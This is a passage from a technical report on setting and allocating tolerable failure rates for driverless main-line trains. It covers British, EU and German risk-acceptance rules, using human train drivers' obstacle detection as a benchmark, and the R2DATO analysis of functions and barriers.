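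The British rule is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. Above an upper limit the risk is intolerable, whatever the benefits. Below that limit, the railway must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The acceptable rate therefore depends on the cost of the available measures, and nobody can work it out until there are designs to compare.

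The rules can give quite different answers for the same railway. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100 trains runs 600,000 train-hours a year, and each train has 20 functions whose failure leads directly to an accident. Suppose that each train carries 200 people and an accident kills 40 of them. Suppose also that the existing line, with drivers, has had such accidents at a rate of 5×10^-9 per train-hour, and that a railway already meeting the EU target could halve its failure rates for €10 million.

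| Rule | Limit for each function, per hour | Limit for all 20 functions, per train-hour | Expected deaths a year across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU design target | 10^-9 | 2×10^-8 | 0.48 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 5×10^-9 | 10^-7 | 2.4 |
| Globally at least as good | 2.5×10^-10 | 5×10^-9 | 0.12 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | 5×10^-10 | 10^-8 | 0.24 |

The British rule requires comparing costs and benefits. Halving the failure rates would prevent 0.24 deaths a year, or 7.2 over 30 years. If the railway values preventing one death at €3 million, the benefit is about €22 million, more than twice the cost, so the railway has to make the improvement. It would not have to if the improvement cost €500 million. The EU targets do not require this comparison, because the proposer can stop once it has demonstrated a failure rate of 10^-9.

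How the rules rank in strictness also depends on the railway. If the existing line had an accident rate of 10^-6 per train-hour, the "at least as good" rule would become the most lenient and would permit 24 deaths a year. Acmena gives a similar case, a lightly equipped line where staff authorise train movements by written or spoken orders. A simple protection system based on image recognition could arguably make such a line safer, and the operator might then introduce it without meeting any numerical target.

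Minimum endogenous mortality has a different weakness because it limits the risk to each person without accounting for how many people share that risk. If each passenger travelled only 10 hours a year, the acceptable accident rate would rise to 5×10^-6 per train-hour. The fleet could then have three accidents and 120 deaths a year while every passenger's risk stayed within the limit. Some versions of the rule therefore set a stricter limit for accidents that could kill many people at once.

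### The German risk matrix

The German pre-standard DIN VDE V 0831-103 gives a method for setting a THR on main-line railways without a full calculation. The pre-standard dates from 2014 and was updated in 2020 to match the CSM-RA. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, a federal research institute, commissioned the ATO-RISK project, which chose this method to derive acceptance criteria for GoA 3 and 4.

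In this semi-quantitative method, analysts choose from ordered categories and a table converts their choices into a number. They first define the function and the situations in which a train uses it, then work out what each type of failure could cause. If no code of practice or reference system applies, they assign the failure to an accident category, such as hitting an obstacle. They then rate any barriers from tables, checking whether the barriers depend on one another. A risk score matrix gives the THR for the combination.

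Most of the numerical work is already built into the matrix. Its developers checked the accident categories against Deutsche Bahn's accident database and assumed a credible but worse-than-average outcome for each. They also checked that the matrix reproduces the level of safety accepted today on German main lines for interlockings, level crossings and train control. It therefore partly resembles the French rule, because a new function gets a target consistent with those of existing ones.

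ATO-RISK uses this method because Germany has too few data for a fully quantitative analysis. An earlier attempt to analyse radio-based train operation had shown how many parameters would need estimates. For obstacle detection, these might include how often trees fall on the line, how often they do so beyond a curve, and how often hitting one derails a train. If an analysis multiplies five such numbers, each known to within a factor of 3 and with independent errors, the result is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. For a calculated THR of 10^-8, the correct value could be anywhere from just under 10^-9 to just over 10^-7, which covers the whole of SIL 4 and SIL 3.

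Such a result would also be hard to reconcile with the CSM-RA, under which minor changes in the assumptions must not significantly change the requirements. A matrix with broad categories is more stable, but analysts who choose different accident categories will still get different targets. Because the assumptions are cautious, a target may also be stricter than a precise calculation would justify.

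The categories can also be hard to apply to driverless trains. The obstacle category covers objects that block only part of the space the train needs, usually near the ground, such as a fallen tree or a forgotten brake shoe. It does not cover other trains or obstacles placed on purpose. Few accident data exist for speeds above 160 km/h, so analysts need a separate argument there and may have to choose a more severe category. Some older analyses behind existing targets also relied on staff to reduce the risk. ATO-RISK has to find those assumptions and turn them into requirements for the automation, because there will no longer be a driver to fulfil them.

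The project covers ordinary train movements on the federal network, but not shunting, passengers getting on and off, or the change from normal running to a fallback mode. It also doesn't specify which obstacles a train must detect, which a parallel project, ATO-SENSE, studied. The resulting targets must not make railways less safe than they are today at GoA 2. Other countries could in principle use the same method, although a fenced line might need different assumptions and therefore different targets.

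### Does a number mislead?

One objection to numerical targets is that they give a false sense of control over new technology. Because the calculation covers only hardware, a supplier could concentrate on proving a failure rate of 10^-9 for the processor while the image recognition that runs on it fails far more often. Acmena points out that injury statistics do not help before such a system enters service, because it has no history.

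Supporters of numerical targets argue that without a number there is no common basis for comparing or accepting designs. ATO-RISK derives its requirements regardless of technology, so a function has to meet the same tolerable hazard rate (THR) whether it uses relays or artificial intelligence. Acmena also concludes that railways should keep THRs for disruptive technologies, but would add safety performance indicators, which are measurable limits on how often the learned part of a system makes a mistake. It suggests two for a hypothetical train protection system that reads trackside signs. The system should misread a marker board no more than 0.001% of the time over any third of a second, and it should fail to enforce a movement authority no more than once in 100 million train-kilometres.

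Acmena mistakenly equates the first indicator with a TFFR of about 9.3×10^-10 per hour. It divides the error probability per interval, 10^-5, by the 10,800 third-of-a-second intervals in an hour, when it should multiply. If every interval required a correct reading, the rate would be 0.11 misreadings an hour. In practice the rate depends on how often the train passes a board and whether it gets several chances to read each one. With one chance per board, the rate is 10^-5 per hour if the train meets one board an hour, and 9.3×10^-10 per hour only if it meets one every 10,800 hours.

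The second indicator, one failure in 100 million kilometres, is easier to convert. At an average of 60 km/h, it equals 6×10^-7 failures per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Acmena expects the system's hardware to achieve 10^-9 failures per hour, so the indicator would allow the whole system to fail 600 times as often as its hardware. An assessor can find both discrepancies with simple arithmetic, but only because Acmena stated its targets as numbers.

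## Using the human driver as the benchmark

Under the CSM-RA, a proposer can sometimes compare a new system with one that railways already accept instead of meeting an hourly target. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that the accepted system can be the human driver. An obstacle detector would then have to detect obstacles at least as well as drivers do. Tagiew and Balaji work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, but their argument is not an official position of the German railway authority.

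### The legal argument

Tagiew and Balaji interpret "reference system" to include a human train driver. The wording of the CSM-RA allows this, because only the definition of a *technical* system excludes human operators. A reference system may also cover a single hazard, so the machine does not have to do everything a driver does. The proposer can list the driver's functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and compare the machine with the driver on each.

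It is difficult to meet the requirement that the two systems have similar functions, interfaces and conditions of use. The outputs are easy to match, since both the driver and the machine apply the brake and sound the horn. For the inputs, Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a machine that uses one needs only a fairly simple comparison of performance. If the inputs differ, the proposer needs another reference system or another acceptance principle. A train with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would therefore probably lose the simpler route to approval, even though it might detect obstacles at night that no driver could see.

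Human drivers and image-recognition models process visual information differently. A driver who has never seen a sofa on the track still knows to brake for it, but a trained model may fail to identify it as an obstacle. A gap in training data also affects the whole fleet, while a driver's lapse of attention affects one train, so comparing average miss rates can hide a difference in risk.

A driver's job also involves more than sight. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) distinguishes seeing an obstacle from noticing a collision, which drivers do by sound and feel. A camera system that matched a driver's eyesight would still need another function to detect collisions.

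Finally, using the driver as the benchmark requires knowing how well drivers perform. The CSM-RA allows evidence of this from safety analyses or safety records. Tagiew and Balaji consider records the most realistic source, but operators rarely publish them. Simulator studies are less realistic but much easier to control.

### Drivers in the simulator

*Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ATO-SENSE project's experiments with 43 qualified drivers, 18 in a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Each driver drove three routes and sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The researchers used cubes because human figures might have distressed drivers who had been in real accidents.

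The cubes measured 90 or 180 cm and were either bright orange, like a safety vest, or a brown with about half the contrast. They appeared when the train was about 800 metres away, on straight, nearly level track. Trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Drivers drove on sight, with PZB (a German protection system used with lineside signals) or with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows instructions in the cab.

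Tagiew and Balaji describe a dataset of 711 measurements of reaction time, distance to the cube and time to arrival. Milius and colleagues pooled 702 of them after further cleaning. The table gives their geometric mean reaction times, which are less affected by a few very slow reactions than ordinary means are. The distances in brackets are a simple conversion that assumes the train kept a constant speed, and show how far away the cube still was.

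| Speed and system | Large, high contrast | Large, low contrast | Small, high contrast | Small, low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, PZB | 4.1 s (750 m) | 7.2 s (720 m) | 11.8 s (670 m) | 13.7 s (650 m) |
| 100 km/h, PZB | 2.5 s (730 m) | 3.0 s (720 m) | 4.1 s (690 m) | 5.9 s (640 m) |
| 160 km/h, ETCS | 1.2 s (750 m) | 1.5 s (730 m) | 3.0 s (660 m) | 3.2 s (660 m) |

Reactions took longer at low speed because a slow train takes longer to get close enough for the cube to stand out, but the detection distances hardly differed. A target expressed only as a reaction time could therefore be misleading, and a detection distance is easier to compare with a braking distance. At 160 km/h and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train needs about 990 metres to stop, so even an instant reaction at 800 metres would have been too late.

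The averages also combine very different results from the two simulators. For the small, low-contrast cube at 160 km/h, the mean was 4.8 seconds in Berlin and 2.3 seconds at DLR. Much of this difference probably comes from the displays. A real 90 cm cube at 800 metres spans about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The Berlin screen showed it at 3.8 and the DLR projector at 6.7, so the Berlin times are probably the better guide to how drivers see real objects. A regulator that took its benchmark from DLR alone would require the machine to match drivers who saw enlarged obstacles.

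### The missing count of overlooked cubes

Neither the project report nor the cleaned dataset gives the number of cubes that drivers overlooked. Tagiew and Balaji note this and suggest working it out from the raw data or running more experiments. This may be the most important number for a safety comparison, because even a late reaction can reduce the harm from a collision, but a driver who overlooks an obstacle doesn't react at all.

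The design of the experiments does set an upper limit on the share of cubes that drivers missed. Each Berlin driver should have met 17 cubes and each DLR driver 18, for a total of 756. The dataset has 711 measurements, so drivers can have missed at most 45 cubes, or 6%. The true share is probably lower, since Milius and colleagues attribute the 19 missing Berlin measurements to wrong time stamps or technical faults. But even with no misses, 756 cubes would be too few to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.4%.

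Milius and colleagues also modelled the chance that a driver has not yet noticed a cube after a given time. In the Berlin simulator, with the train at 100 km/h under PZB, the chance is 51% five seconds after a small, bright cube appears. For the large, bright cube at DLR, they report 35%, but their coefficients give 3.5%. The model cannot be used to estimate a miss rate because it assumes that the driver eventually notices every cube.

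Drivers in service could perform worse or better than the participants in the experiments. The participants knew that cubes would appear, drove for about half an hour at a time and did not have to decide whether an object was dangerous. In service, a driver may be seven hours into a shift, and most objects need no reaction. However, real drivers know their routes and where to expect trouble, and the danger is real. Milius and colleagues expected ETCS to slow reactions by drawing drivers' eyes to the cab display, but they found no significant difference from PZB in their regression, possibly because drivers who expect a cube keep looking out for it.

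### How far drivers can see

Field experiments avoid the problem of screens. Tagiew and Balaji collected published sighting distances, mostly medians. In German trials, drivers saw a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres by day, a car at 300 metres and a person in ordinary clothes at 240 metres. At night all three distances fell below 60 metres. Russian trials in good light gave averages of 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one, and distances across the two ranged from 106 to 600 metres. Japanese accident records give much shorter distances, with medians of 60 metres for trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks, perhaps because they leave out successful stops.

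Tagiew calculates that a train travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs 652 metres to stop. The same formula gives the speed at which the train would hit an object if braking began when the driver saw the object.

| Object and conditions | Median sighting distance | Speed at impact, braking from 130 km/h | Highest speed from which the train could stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in safety jacket, day | 400 m | 81 km/h | 102 km/h |
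| Car, day | 300 m | 96 km/h | 88 km/h |
| Person, day | 240 m | 103 km/h | 79 km/h |
| Car or person, night | under 60 m | over 124 km/h | under 39 km/h |

Even when the train cannot stop in time, seeing the obstacle can save lives. Someone in a stranded car can hear the horn from about 350 metres, so a train driver who sees the car at 300 metres and sounds the horn gives the occupant nearly 10 seconds to get out. If the driver doesn't see the car until 60 metres, the occupant has less than 2 seconds.

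Lahneche and colleagues (2024), cited by Tagiew and Balaji, analysed two years of accidents in an unnamed European region. They estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), but only about 12% across all conditions. The width of the interval is a problem for a benchmark, because a machine that avoided 20% of collisions in good visibility could be better or worse than the drivers it replaced.

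German investigators seldom blame the driver for accidents involving people or level crossings. Milius and colleagues reviewed official reports from 2014 to 2020 and found the driver responsible in two of 19 such accidents. Driver errors were more common in collisions between trains, where they contributed to 12 of 33. Most of those were signal-related errors, which automatic train protection can guard against.

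### Human error probability

Railway standards usually express a driver's reliability as a human error probability (HEP), the share of attempts at a task in which a person makes an error:

HEP = errors ÷ opportunities for error

A driver who overlooks 2 obstacles in 1,000 has a human error probability (HEP) of 0.002 for that task. Tagiew and Balaji point out that a task is not quite the same as a function, because a task has steps and a goal while a function has inputs and outputs. "Watch the track" is a task, and "report any object at least 90 cm wide within 400 metres" is closer to a function. The two need to correspond before anyone compares them.

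ATO-RISK estimated human error probabilities (HEPs) for several cases of obstacle detection through human reliability analysis, a theoretical method. An analyst typically starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and adjusts it for influences such as stress, tiredness or poor visibility. The method gives a figure even for cases nobody has measured, but Tagiew and Balaji describe it as the least realistic way to obtain one.

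An HEP is a probability per demand, so comparing it with an hourly target requires a demand rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drivers miss one obstacle in 1,000. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed two demands in 24 hours for their freight train. Large objects on the track are much rarer. About 80% of the 17 drivers whom Milius and colleagues interviewed met one less than once a year. The second row of the table assumes one large object per 1,000 driving hours.

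| Obstacles met | Missed obstacles per hour at an HEP of 10^-3 | HEP needed for 10^-7 per hour | HEP needed for 10^-9 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 24 hours | 8.3×10^-5 | 1.2×10^-6 | 1.2×10^-8 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |

Even if obstacles are rare, this driver would miss them ten times as often as the EU's target for critical accidents allows, and a thousand times as often as its 10^-9 target for catastrophic accidents allows. Barriers narrow the gap by preventing some missed obstacles from causing accidents. Still, few drivers could plausibly meet the 10^-9 target if the law applied it to them as it does to equipment.

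### Matching or exceeding the driver

The practical case for matching the driver is that, as Tagiew notes, it avoids most of the data that explicit risk estimation needs. If both face the same obstacles, the demand rate *d* cancels out:

(p_machine × d) ÷ (p_driver × d) = p_machine ÷ p_driver

The resulting target is also practical to test. About 3,000 representative encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that a machine misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. Supporters can also argue that a machine as good as the driver leaves the railway no more dangerous than before. A stricter requirement may even defeat its own purpose if it keeps human drivers in service who could not meet it themselves.

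The main argument against this benchmark is that human sight is a poor standard where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to stop in time. By day a driver at 130 km/h sees a person far too late to stop, and at night barely has time to brake. If a thermal camera could detect people several times as far away in the dark, a benchmark based on human drivers would give the supplier no reason to fit one. People may also be less forgiving of a machine than of a driver, especially if a whole fleet repeats the same mistake.

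The accident estimates suggest that, of 1,000 obstacles that would cause a collision if nobody reacted, drivers would avoid about 118 across all conditions. A machine that failed to notice one in 1,000 of those 118 would add about 0.1 collisions. One that did as well in all conditions as drivers do in good visibility would avoid 284, or 166 more than the drivers. On these figures, seeing better in the dark and in bad weather would prevent far more collisions than lowering the miss rate from 10^-3 towards 10^-9.

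The benchmark also depends on which driver it describes. Half of all sightings happen closer than the median sighting distance, so a machine could match the median and still be worse in the cases that matter most. In the DLR simulator, the mean reaction to a small, low-contrast cube at 40 km/h under PZB was 15.7 seconds, but the spread suggests that about one reaction in six took longer than 40 seconds. Tagiew therefore proposes rating a detector by the distance at which it has found a chosen percentage of obstacles, together with its hourly rate of false alarms. False alarms belong in the comparison because many trains cannot release an emergency brake until they have stopped, so a detector tuned only to avoid misses could bring the line to a standstill.

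Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard excludes the drunk, tired and reckless drivers who are included in ordinary crash statistics. The gap between the average driver and a careful and competent one would be smaller on railways, where every driver is trained and medically examined. But even a careful and competent train driver cannot see an unlit car at 300 metres on a dark night.

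Railways can use the driver's performance as a minimum and also set an hourly failure target. The driver's performance can determine what the detector must detect and from how far away, for example a person at 240 metres by day, with a longer distance at night wherever sensors allow it. The hourly target can limit how often an undetected hardware fault disables the detector. A detector that meets only the hourly target may be extremely reliable but see no further than a driver.

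## Dividing the target among functions and barriers

A wrong traction command, a holding brake that never engages or a faulty check before departure can cause a train to move while passengers are boarding. Once a railway has a target for such a hazard, engineers must decide how often each function may fail and how much protection will come from other equipment, staff or circumstances.

The traditional method works from the top down. CENELEC described it for signalling in a 2007 technical report, which it withdrew in 2018. The railway authority lists the hazards and sets a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for each. The supplier then divides each THR among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. If any one failure is enough to cause it, the failure rates add up, so each function gets only a share of the THR. If the hazard occurs only when two protections both fail, each may fail far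 more often than the THR.

In CENELEC's level-crossing example, the roadside warnings as a whole may fail undetected 10^-7 times an hour. The lights and the gates may each fail at 7×10^-6, because road users lose all warning only when both are out of action. The figures fit if a hidden failure lasts about 1,000 hours before staff find it:

2 × (7×10^-6)² × 1,000 ≈ 10^-7 per hour

They also require that no single cause disables both. The supplier has to check that assumption, which may lead to rules for how staff use the equipment.

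Engineers can also work from the bottom up, asking what happens when each function fails. Foreste and colleagues did this for driverless main-line trains in a study for R2DATO, the European project on digital and automated train operation. The study, first issued in December 2024 and revised in December 2025, describes the method in detail and records where the safety analysts and the designers disagreed.

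### Tracing a failure to the train

The analysis covers three modules on board the train. The driving module accelerates, brakes and stops the train, and starts the door sequence. The processing module handles incidents that the driver or attendant would otherwise handle, such as a fire alarm or a trapped passenger. The repository exchanges data, including the timetable and route map, with the trackside. The specification gives these modules 45 functions. The railways and suppliers in the project divided the functions among themselves, and a second analyst reviewed each one.

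The analysts considered five ways each output of every function could fail. The table applies them to the driving module's request for traction, using illustrative examples.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No traction when the train should start | Delay, or rolling back on a gradient |
| Commission | Traction while the train stands at a platform | Movement during boarding |
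| Early | Traction before the doors have closed | Movement with open doors |
| Late | Traction after the brake has released | Rolling back on a gradient |
| Incorrect | Too much traction | Excessive force between vehicles |

Foreste and colleagues excluded sabotage and cyberattacks from their analysis. For each failure, they recorded the effect on the function, then on its module, and finally on the train and the railway. If the final effect was a hazard, they linked it to a type of accident, which determined the severity. They classed any collision or derailment of a passenger train as catastrophic.

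The severity of the possible accident determines the initial TFFR. The analysts used the CSM-RA's design targets of 10^-9 per hour for catastrophic accidents and 10^-7 per hour for critical ones. They added targets of 10^-6 per hour for accidents that can injure but not kill, and 10^-5 per hour for those that can cause only minor injuries.

The analysts applied codes of practice to a few hazards. The specifications for European train control, for example, cover speeding and running past the end of a movement authority. A French code for sanding equipment, which drops sand on the rails to improve grip, allows excessive sanding at most 10^-8 times an hour, because sand can disturb points and track circuits. The function that inhibits sanding has the same final TFFR. The analysts found no suitable reference system for any hazard, so they estimated the risk explicitly for most.

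### Credit for barriers

The initial TFFR assumes that nothing intervenes between the failure and the accident. If an independent barrier would stop most of these accidents, the function may fail more often:

final TFFR = initial TFFR × risk reduction factor

A barrier that fails on one demand in 100 has a risk reduction factor of 100. Foreste and colleagues distinguish three kinds of barrier and estimate the factor differently for each.

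- **Technical barriers** are safety functions in other systems, such as ATP. Their factor depends on how often the barrier fails and how often staff inspect it.
- **Human barriers** depend on people, such as staff who check that a train is empty before it leaves service. Their factor depends on the task, the working conditions and stress.
- **Physical barriers** are circumstances that an accident requires. A train without its holding brake rolls away only if the track slopes, so if 30% of platforms slope enough, the factor is about 3.3.

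By the λτ/2 approximation given earlier, a technical barrier that fails at 10^-5 per hour has a factor of 100 if staff inspect it every 2,000 hours, but only about 10 if they inspect it every 20,000 hours. *Safety allocations methodology for a new train* (Cozzarin, 2017) links the factor to the barrier's SIL instead, so that engineers need not specify early in a project how long a failed barrier may go unnoticed, though someone must still set the inspection interval later.

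Taking credit for a barrier creates an obligation for somebody else. Foreste and colleagues turn the technical and human barriers into safety-related application conditions, which are requirements for systems and people outside the automation. Their hazard log records who must fulfil each condition, such as the maker of another module or the writer of a manual. If they do not fulfil it, the final TFFR is no longer valid, even if the function works as its supplier promised.

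### Excessive traction, from 10^-9 to 10^-7

One function of the driving module regulates traction and braking, and it can fail by requesting too much traction. If locomotives at the rear then push much harder than those at the front pull, they compress the train, which can derail on a curve or on points set for a diverging route. Derailment counts as catastrophic, so the initial TFFR is 10^-9 per hour.

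The function's final TFFR is 10^-7. It applies to the whole function, which can also cause speeding or movement during boarding, so it has to be strict enough for the most demanding of these hazards. For excessive traction, the barriers must therefore have received a factor of at least 100:

10^-9 × 100 = 10^-7 per hour

This credit moves the function from SIL 4 to SIL 2. (The description of the hazard log lists starting values only from 10^-8 upwards, which would make the factor 10, but the method itself prescribes 10^-9.)

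In the earlier example, a fleet of 100 trains runs 18 million train-hours in 30 years. At a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, the function could be expected to fail 1.8 times. If barriers stop 99 out of 100 such failures from causing a derailment, the expected number of derailments is 0.018. If there is no barrier and every failure causes a derailment, the expected number is 1.8.

Six barriers in the annexes apply to this function. Five deal with speed, open doors or a train that rolls when it should stand still. The sixth, which is only proposed, would address excessive traction by having the train control and management system (TCMS), the vehicle's central computer, limit the force.

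The designers replied that every automated train would have ATP, which can cut traction, and that the automation would have data on the train's freight. The safety analysts answered that ATP can help only if something detects the excessive traction and triggers it. They added that freight data is no barrier, because the automation that receives it is what has failed. They suggested a rule limiting the difference in force between the rear and the front on curves and points. Groups representing suppliers and railways were to study the rule before anyone made a formal change request. Until this barrier exists, the annexes offer no basis for relaxing the 10^-9 requirement for excessive traction.

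### Contrasting results

Foreste and colleagues give a final TFFR for most functions. The SILs in the table follow from the bands given earlier.

| Function | Module | Final TFFR per hour | Level | Possible result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start door opening | Driving | 10^-9 | SIL 4 | Doors open away from a platform |
| Monitor system status | Processing | 10^-9 | SIL 4 | Train runs with failed safety equipment |
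| Deactivate driver vigilance device | Processing | 3.3×10^-8 | SIL 3 | Device stays off when a driver takes over |
| Regulate traction and braking | Driving | 10^-7 | SIL 2 | Excessive traction, or movement during boarding |
| Check departure conditions | Driving | 3.3×10^-7 | SIL 2 | Train leaves too early |
| Compute operational speed | Driving | 10^-6 | SIL 1 | Planned speed is too high |
| Monitor fire alarm | Processing | 10^-5 | Basic Integrity | Late or missing response to a fire |
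| Stop at the intended location | Driving | above 10^-4 | Basic Integrity | Train stops away from the platform |

The target for door opening stays at 10^-9 even though the function already has barriers. The TCMS blocks the doors at speed and releases them only below 3 km/h, but neither check keeps them shut when the train has stopped short of the platform. Checking that the train is aligned with the platform would help, and the analysts propose that ATP should do this.

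The same proposed check is the only barrier listed for stopping at the intended location, a function whose final TFFR is at least 100,000 times more lenient. This makes some sense, since stopping in the wrong place harms nobody if the doors stay shut. However, the door function can only keep them shut if it gets the train's position from a source that did not give the stopping function a wrong position.

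The analysis also assigns very different TFFRs to two functions that can apply excessive traction. Too much force from the function that controls a locomotive's initial traction can pull a train apart, yet its final TFFR is above 10^-4, compared with 10^-7 for regulating traction. The lower speed at starting may justify part of the difference. Both results rely on proposed traction monitoring, and the analysts note that the two proposals should be discussed together.

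Working from the bottom up also makes it easy to overlook the total rate for a hazard. Three functions can make a train move when it should be secured: regulating traction, requesting the holding brake and checking departure conditions. Their final TFFRs are 10^-7, 10^-7 and 3.3×10^-7, which total 5.3×10^-7 per hour. If all three only just met their limits, the example fleet would have about one such failure every three years, before counting any protection from barriers. Under the top-down method, the three functions would have to share one THR.

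The tables of final rates leave out six of the 45 functions. One selects the train's reflex response to an incident, and another starts the uncoupling of two trains. Both belong to the operations that the analysts left as open points.

### The driving module

Under the final TFFRs, seven of the driving module's 14 functions need only Basic Integrity, which the designers had assumed would be enough for the whole module. Two others need SIL 1, four need SIL 2, and door opening needs SIL 4.

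The assumption comes from trains with drivers, because the module reuses the core functions of GoA 2 equipment. RCA's *ATO AV specification* (2019), a draft from a European effort to design a common signalling architecture, describes the onboard driving subsystem as having "no safety function" because another subsystem supervises it. This principle is sound if the supervisor checks everything that can go wrong. ATP checks speed and distance, but at GoA 2 the driver notices if the train has stopped short of the platform.

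Foreste and colleagues give three options for keeping the module at Basic Integrity, which can be combined.

**Documenting existing barriers** is the cheapest option because it requires no new equipment. It might be enough for the function that computes operational speed. Under the analysts' rule, a function needs only Basic Integrity if outside barriers fully control its hazards, and they accept that ATP fully controls speeding. They still leave this function at 10^-6.

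**Adding independent barriers**, such as a traction monitor, would suit the functions at SIL 2. Relaxing the target for regulating traction from 10^-7 to 10^-5 would require a further factor of 100 in risk reduction, beyond the credit already given. Every type of train that uses the module would need the new equipment.

**Having the processing module supervise the driving module** would leave the driving module unchanged, but the supervisor would need the higher integrity level. If the driving module sent a wrong door command once in 10^5 hours, the supervisor would have to block all but one in 10,000 of these commands to reach 10^-9 per hour. It would also need to determine the train's position independently. Both modules get route data from the repository, so a wrong platform position in the map could cause errors in both. The functions that acquire the map data and match it to the route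 therefore have final TFFRs of 10^-9.

An alternative is to develop the seven functions to the levels they need, but this would sacrifice the GoA 2 compatibility the designers wanted. It could also raise the cost of the whole module, unless the supplier can prove that its Basic Integrity functions cannot interfere with the others. For door opening, supervision looks more promising than documentation, because existing barriers do not check the train's position. The analysts recommend a dedicated task force of architects, designers and safety specialists, and expect the designers to find better solutions than the analysts did.

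### Barriers that assumed a driver

Many existing barriers were designed for trains with a driver in the cab. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a conventional train, for example, a signal sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within 10 seconds. The driver can override the brake to avoid stopping in a tunnel. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre, but the radio link may not work everywhere. Where the link fails, automatic braking after 10 seconds could stop a burning train in a tunnel. Foreste and colleagues conclude that this barrier cannot be used directly at GoA 3 or 4, and they ask whether the EU's technical specification can be amended.

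Removing staff also changes who acts as a human barrier. One proposal relies on passengers to notice a fire and raise the alarm if the automatic function fails. It can claim credit for this risk reduction only if the task counts as intuitive, with clear rules and good training. Operators can't train passengers as they would an attendant, and can give them only signs and announcements. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) reserves SILs for electronic functions, so the project has to justify the credit in some other way.

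### Barriers that do not exist or are not independent

The analysis lists 20 barriers that still need discussion with the designers, and 16 of them are only proposals. Crediting a proposed barrier is reasonable while the design is developing, provided that someone withdraws the credit if the designers reject the barrier. A function's integrity requirement can depend heavily on such credit. The fire alarm function's final TFFR of 10^-5 requires only Basic Integrity, but six of its 15 listed barriers are proposals, including an automatic stop at a safe place and coordinated evacuation.

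A barrier against fire also shows why independence needs checking. Under a European fire standard, a burning train must be able to keep running until it reaches a place where passengers can get out. On a driverless train, that requires the driving module to keep regulating traction. Foreste and colleagues assume that all the barriers are fully independent of the three modules, but point out that the fire barrier fails if the driving module does.

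Barriers can depend on one another as well. The TCMS provides or helps provide at least six of the existing barriers, including the interlock that blocks traction while doors are open and the holding brake application. If two barriers each fail on one demand in 100 and are independent, their combined factor is 10,000. If a TCMS fault disables both on one demand in 1,000, the factor falls to about 900.

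Shared data can create the same problem. The analysts credit ATP with full control of speeding only if its input data are correct. If the automation uses wrong braking data and passes the same data to ATP, both can calculate an unsafe speed. One proposed barrier is for ATP to check the data against another source.

### Analyses that stop at a boundary

R2DATO left perception and remote driving to separate safety analyses. Foreste and colleagues warn that perception is hard to separate from the processing module, because avoiding an obstacle requires perception to detect it and the module to react. The function that chooses a considered reaction to an incident has a final TFFR of 10^-7. If perception were also allotted 10^-7 for the same hazard, their combined failure rate could reach 2×10^-7, even if each analysis were correct by itself.

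A separate top-down analysis was also meant to look for hazards that do not come from any single function. For example, a passenger who climbs down onto the track after a train stops in a tunnel may be in danger even if every function has worked as specified. Europe's Rail had planned a work package to cover safety centrally for this part of the project. Foreste and colleagues worked within it but did not know whether anyone had planned to combine the separate results.

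*Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a Dutch trial in which a converted passenger train ran at GoA 4 in mixed traffic between Hengelo and Enschede, with remote supervision and remote driving as a fallback. The train used the existing Dutch lineside signalling through an adapter to European train control. The credit that Foreste and colleagues give ATP depends on Full Supervision or On Sight mode, so the trial's operators could not simply reuse it and needed a separate analysis of the fallback.

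### Findings that never reached the design

R2DATO's predecessor, X2Rail-4, had already looked for hazards in version 0.3.0 of the specification. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, its safety analysis was supposed to identify which building blocks were relevant to safety. Foreste and colleagues report that the analysis identified hazards but did not assess barriers or SILs. The analysts mostly just handed their list to the designers, who followed up only some of the findings. Problems that X2Rail-4 had found with the driving module were still unresolved in version 1.0.0.

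The same thing could happen again, because the specification has kept changing. The hazard analysis covers version 1.0.0, but its table linking hazards to requirements refers to version 1.2.0. The demonstration trains use version 1.1.0, according to Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026). The operational requirements for GoA 3 and 4 are also unsettled. The European Union Agency for Railways' *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2024) includes them only for information, although those for GoA 1 and 2 are agreed.

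Foreste and colleagues intend to analyse the safety impact of each later version. They also want the designers to confirm that every barrier is feasible and to write it into the specification as a requirement. The engineers building the train have no reason to include a barrier that appears only in the safety analysts' log.

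## Evidence for hardware and conventional software

After engineers set a function's tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the supplier must show that the equipment will meet it. A computer built from ordinary industrial parts might fail once in 100,000 hours, or 10^-5 per hour, which is 10,000 times too often for a function that must reach 10^-9. Better parts alone cannot achieve that large a reduction, so designers combine parts in such a way that a single failure either has no effect or stops the train.

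### Surviving a single fault

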